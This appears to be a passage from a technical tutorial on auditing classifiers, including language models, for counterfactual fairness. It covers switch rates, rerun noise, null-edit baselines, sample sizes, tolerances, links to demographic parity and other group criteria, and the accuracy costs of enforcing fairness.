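Suppose changing A lowers every applicant's score by 0.02, and a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. If 150 of 1,000 applicants score between 0.50 and 0.52, 15 per cent of the decisions switch. If the lender raises its threshold to 0.80 and only 10 applicants score between 0.80 and 0.82, the switch rate falls to 1 per cent, even though the classifier has not changed. Switch rates from lenders with different thresholds are therefore hard to compare.

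*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures unfairness by the total effect, E|Ŷ(a) − Ŷ(a')|, the average size of the change in a person's score when the protected attribute changes from a to a'. It is zero only if no score changes. The auditor should also report the average signed change, which shows whom the change favours, and the largest individual changes, which an average can hide.

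### Outputs that vary between runs

A language model that samples its answers can change its decision when nothing about the person has changed. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient descriptions and recording six yes-or-no actions. Two runs of the same description disagreed about an action 8.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

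Let p be the probability of a favourable decision for x, and p' the probability for x'. If the auditor runs each input once, the two decisions differ with probability

p(1 − p') + p'(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2p'(1 − p')] + (p' − p)².

The term in square brackets adds the rates at which two runs of the same input give different decisions, one rate for each input. The effect of A appears only as a square, so raising someone's chance of approval by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the expected switch rate. The effect can even be hidden entirely. If p = 0.6 and p' = 0.7, the decisions for the two inputs differ 46 per cent of the time, while the decisions from two runs of the original input differ 48 per cent of the time. A switch rate no higher than the rerun rate is therefore not evidence of fairness.

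The original definition of counterfactual fairness requires p = p' for each person, and checking this for one person takes many runs. Even with 100 runs of each input, the margin of error for the difference can be 14 percentage points. It is much easier to test whether decisions shift in one direction across many people. If A has no effect, a switch is equally likely to go either way, so the auditor can compare the two counts with the heads and tails of fair coin tosses, which is called McNemar's test. In the earlier lender example, 30 women gained approval and 4 lost it. If that lender's decisions were random and sex had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in a million. The test can miss effects that help some people and harm others equally.

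*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a similar test on language models that judge whether a text is biased. It compares each model's decision on a noisy text with its decision on the clean text. This removes differences between models from the comparison, but unless the outputs are deterministic, the result still includes disagreement that would appear if the same text were run twice.

The rerun rate also depends on the settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the rate fell by 39 per cent when they took a majority vote over five runs. When they turned off random sampling, three of the four models they ran on their own machines gave the same answer on every rerun, but a model hosted by an outside company still varied. An audit with sampling turned off may therefore test a different system from the one in use.

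### Separating the generator's error from the effect of the attribute

Generating x' can have side effects, such as smoother skin in a photograph or better grammar in a résumé. The null edit shows how much these affect the test result.

Rasal and colleagues and *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) use distances to check null edits. For an invariance test, the auditor also has to run the classifier on the null edit, because the size of a pixel difference doesn't determine whether the decision changes.

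Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" for scores of at least 0.50. It gives a photograph 0.62, the null edit 0.55 and the counterfactual 0.46. The output changes from "yes" to "no", but 0.07 of the 0.16 drop comes from regenerating the picture. If the generator's error is the same in both edited versions, changing the attribute accounts for the other 0.09. Without that error, the counterfactual would have scored 0.53 and the output would still have been "yes".

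It is tempting to subtract the null edit's switch rate from the full edit's, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 photographs:

| Null edit switches the original answer | Full edit gives a different answer from the null edit | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 885 |
| Yes | No | 25 |
| No | Yes | 75 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 |

It is better to compare the two edited versions directly than to subtract one switch rate from the other. The null edit switches 40 answers, or 4 per cent, and the full edit switches 25 + 75 = 100, or 10 per cent. Subtracting gives 6 per cent, but the two edited versions get different answers for 90 photographs, or 9 per cent. Subtraction misses the 15 answers that switched with the null edit but not with the full edit.

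For text, a paraphrase serves as the null edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time. They recommend paraphrases that alter about as many words as the gender edit. When they applied such baselines to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect of gender or writing style. The method can still detect bias, as they used it to find a clear effect of gender when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

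Yang and colleagues test whether a model is more sensitive to gender than to other changes in the text. A model can violate counterfactual fairness even if it is equally sensitive to both. If a deterministic model changes its answer after any small rewording, and the gender-swapped text is exactly what the patient's record would have contained, the model is counterfactually unfair to that patient. Auditors rarely know the counterfactual text word for word, so they should report how often the answer changes after a gender swap and how often it changes after other small rewordings.

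A null edit misses errors that occur only when the attribute changes, and it is hard to define for image editors that use guidance. Xia and colleagues point out that because a null edit changes no attribute, it is unclear which attributes the guidance should strengthen. An alternative baseline is a similarly large edit to something irrelevant, such as the background.

An auditor who can bound both the generator's error and the classifier's sensitivity can also bound the error in the result. Suppose a generated exam score is within 3 points of the correct counterfactual, and each point changes the classifier's output by at most 0.01. The output is then off by at most 0.03, so a measured change of 0.05 means the true change is between 0.02 and 0.08. Zhou and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound how unfair a predictor trained with imperfect counterfactuals can be. For a deep network on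 photographs, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

### How many pairs are enough

Jung and colleagues' study of edited faces had 230 usable pairs from one of its two collections. If the decision switches in 6 of the 230 pairs, the rate is 2.6 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.6 per cent. Even if it switches in none, the true rate could be as high as 1.3 per cent, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of this size would contain no switches. To estimate a rate near 2.6 per cent to within one percentage point, the auditor needs about 970 pairs.

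These figures are valid only if the pairs are independent. If the auditor tests one résumé with 40 different names, all 40 results depend on that résumé and provide less information than results from 40 separate applicants would. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 4,320 comparisons between runs, but they had only 16 patient descriptions and calculated uncertainty by description.

A subgroup can look worst affected by chance alone. Suppose the true switch rate is 3 per cent in every one of 20 subgroups, and the auditor tests 50 people from each. There is about a 73 per cent chance that at least one subgroup will show a rate of 8 per cent or more. The auditor should therefore retest the worst subgroup with new people before reporting that the classifier treats it differently.

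A larger sample reduces only sampling error. If the causal graph is wrong, the test will estimate the wrong quantity however many pairs it uses.

### Choosing a tolerance

For a deterministic classifier, the definition allows no change. An auditor who allows some change, as Russell and colleagues do, has to decide how much a score may move and what share of people may exceed that limit. Both choices depend on the consequences. A movement of 0.01 may be harmless if the lender uses the score only to decide which applications to read first, but not if the score sets the interest rate. Even a switch rate of 1 per cent affects 500 people a year if the lender decides 50,000 applications in that time.

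The rerun rate and the null-edit rate shouldn't serve as tolerances, because they measure how noisy the test is, not how much unfairness is acceptable. If they were used that way, a lender could get a looser tolerance by making its decisions more random.

The auditor should compare the tolerance with the whole interval, not just the estimate. With 6 switches in 230 pairs, the classifier passes if the tolerance is 6 per cent and fails if it is 1 per cent. If the tolerance is 3 per cent, the estimate is below it but the interval extends above it, so the auditor needs more pairs to decide.

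Generali Lince and colleagues show how to adjust a regression model to keep unfairness within a chosen limit, allowing for estimation error. The method does not set that limit, so someone still has to justify it.

### Software

Several open-source tools automate parts of the test. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents a Python library that fits a structural causal model to a user-supplied graph, generates each person's actual and counterfactual data, and compares the predictions. This takes about ten seconds per person, or about one second when run in parallel. For text, Yang and colleagues' package, cfprompt, implements their comparison with a baseline. Bellibatlu and colleagues' FairMedAgent measures how often a clinical agent disagrees with itself. None of these tools can check whether the causal graph is right.

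### Group rates as a check on the model

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and an auditor can test for it without counterfactuals. Under many causal models, a counterfactually fair classifier also satisfies demographic parity, so the auditor can use group rates to check those models.

Suppose A has no causes in the model and shares no hidden causes with the features, and the background variables are independent of one another. The derivation then takes two steps. First, average the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a:

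P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a).

Second, use ignorability, which these assumptions imply. The decisions that people in group a would have received as members of group a' have the same distribution as the decisions that members of a' actually received:

P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a').

The left sides are equal, so the right sides are too, which is demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove this for the usual class of fairness models.

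Kusner and colleagues also require that A and X exactly determine any background variables a predictor uses as inputs. Suppose a college instead has to estimate applicants' knowledge from their grades, and grades are less reliable for one group. Estimates for that group will tend to cluster closer to the average, so fewer of its members will pass a high cut-off, even if both groups are equally knowledgeable.

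If a lender reports no switches under such a model but approves 60 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other, the report and the model can't both be right. Kusner and colleagues point out that data can falsify the implied parity, even though the counterfactuals can't be observed.

The check also works when the classifier isn't fair. Under the same assumptions, for people in group a,

share who gain approval − share who lose it = approval rate in a' − approval rate in a.

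The lender with 200 female applicants approved 80 of them, or 40 per cent. If they were assessed on their counterfactual inputs as men, 30 would gain approval and 4 would lose it, so 106 would be approved, or 53 per cent. The causal model therefore predicts that the lender approves about 53 per cent of men. If it actually approves 70 per cent of 200 male applicants, the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. The equations may be wrong, or sex and the features may be associated for a reason the causal model leaves out.

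This check reveals a contradiction in one of Mahajan's examples. A model predicts law students' grades, and its predictions are 0.978 higher on average for white students than for Black students. The graph has no confounders, so by the equation above, applied to average scores, changing Black students' race to white should raise their predicted grades by 0.978 on average. The library's individual test gives a change of 0.001 and classifies the model as counterfactually fair. Mahajan uses this to illustrate that individual and group fairness can differ, but the two figures are incompatible under the stated graph.

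Parity is the right check for only some audits. Bhadane and colleagues show that without hidden causes, a valid test of parity is also a valid test of ordinary counterfactual fairness, so Berkeley's overall gap counts against it on that criterion, though not if the auditor permits the effect of sex through choice of department. Parity can also fail as a test of counterfactual fairness when there are confounders or selection into the data, or when a feature is correlated with A but not caused by it, such as hair length in Jung and colleagues' photographs.

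### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are practically equivalent. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity, much as above, and argue for the converse. Given any classifier that satisfies parity, they define a new background variable, u, as the classifier's output. Since the outputs have the same distribution in both groups, u is independent of A. A predictor that returns u doesn't change when A changes, so it is counterfactually fair in this new model.

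Silva accepts the first direction for simple graphs but rejects the converse. The proof uses the output as a background variable without showing that it qualifies as one, since a background variable has to stay the same if the person's protected attribute had been different.

A version of Silva's counterexample uses Nadia's college, where the two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages of 60 and 70. Suppose the college admits everyone who scores above their own group's average. It then admits half of each group, which satisfies parity exactly. But the switch rate depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people have and the scores they would have in the other group:

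| Correlation ρ | Switch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 100% |

No data can determine ρ, and the college is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, which additive noise implies here. Silva concludes that parity can imply counterfactual fairness, but only under strong causal assumptions, and that the inference depends mostly on those assumptions.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a classifier with parity, meaning equal approval rates, can fail the test when the causal model is already fixed. Their result applies when they start with the classifier and can then build any causal model. Anyone with that freedom can make such a classifier look counterfactually fair, so auditors have good reason to commit to a model before they run the test.

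### Other group criteria

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which group criterion matches counterfactual fairness in different situations. They assume that A has no causes, and that once we know A, only the parts of the input that A doesn't affect carry information about the recorded outcome. They study three reasons why A might be associated with that outcome:

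- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one. The matching criterion is demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** Sick people and richer people are both more likely to have the lab tests that put them in the data. The matching criterion is equalized odds, which compares people with the same true outcome.
- **Selection on the features.** A bank has repayment records only for its own customers, and both A and their finances affect who becomes one. The matching criterion is calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in both groups.

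In a test on census records with an artificial protected attribute added, a counterfactually fair predictor had a parity gap of only 0.0005 but a calibration gap of 0.82 when there was measurement error. An auditor who checked calibration in that case would have wrongly rejected the predictor.

Anthis and Veitch describe each match as an equivalence, so meeting the right group criterion would also establish counterfactual fairness. The equivalence relies on faithfulness, the assumption that no effects cancel exactly. The college's rule violates this assumption because subtracting each group's average cancels the effect of religion on the admission rates. A developer who trains a classifier to equalise approval rates may create the same kind of cancellation. The equivalence is therefore least reliable for classifiers already adjusted to pass the group test.

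Generali Lince and colleagues find that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of a latent variable V, such as a student's ability. They assume that V is independent of the protected attribute and can be recovered from the student's record. The result uses their resampled version of counterfactual fairness, which compares the probabilities of a decision rather than one person's two decisions.

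This is stricter than overall parity. Suppose half of each group has high ability. A college admits 80 per cent of the high-ability students and 20 per cent of the others in one group, but 60 and 40 per cent in the other. It admits half of each group, so it satisfies overall parity, but it treats equally able students differently.

To run this check, the auditor has to estimate V and sort people into bands. Wide bands mix people of different ability, while narrow bands contain too few people.

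### What enforcing the criterion costs

A developer whose classifier fails the test may want to retrain it to pass. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, warns that this can harm the people it is meant to help. They consider a college that has limited places and values both graduation and racial diversity. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or its path-specific version produces fewer graduates and admits fewer students from the disadvantaged group than some other policy.

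In their main example, the college sees only race and a test score, and the only fair policy is a lottery. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, counterfactual fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. If they could have had any score there, this is an average over everyone in that group. An average can equal the highest value only if every value is that high, so everyone in the other group must have that chance too. Applying the argument in the other direction shows that all applicants must have the same chance, whatever their scores. The argument also applies to the two bell curves in Nadia's college when ρ is strictly between −1 and 1.

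The exception is a model in which race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. The college then doesn't need a lottery, because it can use thresholds that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unusual, but many audits assume them, so a classifier that passes under additive noise might fail if the effect varies unpredictably. Where the lottery result applies, the college cannot use test scores and be exactly fair, which is an argument for allowing some tolerance.

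Zhou and colleagues calculate the cost in accuracy when the background variables are recoverable. The best fair predictor averages the best ordinary predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual inputs, weighted by the size of each group. For regression, the increase in average squared error is

Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²].

Suppose the groups are equally large and A changes everyone's true outcome by 2 points. Var(A) is 0.25, so requiring fairness raises the mean squared error by 0.25 × 4 = 1. The fair prediction lies halfway between the two outcomes, so it is 1 point off for each. If A has no effect on the outcome once we know U, the error doesn't increase, as in the car insurance example. For classification, the increase in loss is the information that A gives about the outcome once we know U.

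*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates how much accuracy is lost when the effect of each causal path is removed, and how much the gap between groups shrinks relative to that loss. On real datasets, it finds that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict.

Anthis and Veitch reply that accuracy on biased data may be the wrong goal. They prove that under selection on the features, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in a population without that selection. The same holds for selection on the outcome if the outcome is equally common in both populations. In their experiment with selection on the outcome, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1 against 87.7 per cent) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6 against 85.7 per cent). Their proof doesn't cover cases where A affects the outcome, because their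 assumptions rule out such an effect.

Silva replies that predictions and decisions are different. A college can use a counterfactually fair prediction of first-year grades and then set a minimum intake from a particular background. This lets the college pursue diversity but doesn't guarantee more graduates. Silva also raises a harder problem, in which a fair prediction may lead a bank to lend to someone whose business is more likely to fail because customers are prejudiced. Refusing the loan would add to the owner's disadvantage, but granting it could leave them in debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the risk.

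Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, argue that the criterion can also be too lenient. Their example is an employer who wants to serve as many customers as possible and uses applicants' age and gender to guess who will take parental leave. The protected attribute is parental leave, which happens after the application and so can't affect it. Every hiring rule based on the application is therefore counterfactually fair, including one that rejects applicants likely to take leave.

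They propose changing the employer's goal instead of restricting its decisions. If the employer judges working hours relative to what is normal for people who do or don't take leave, it gains nothing by predicting who will take leave. Nilforoshan and colleagues favour including diversity in the college's goal. Both approaches require the institution to state what it values, and neither shows an individual applicant whether the decision would have been different.
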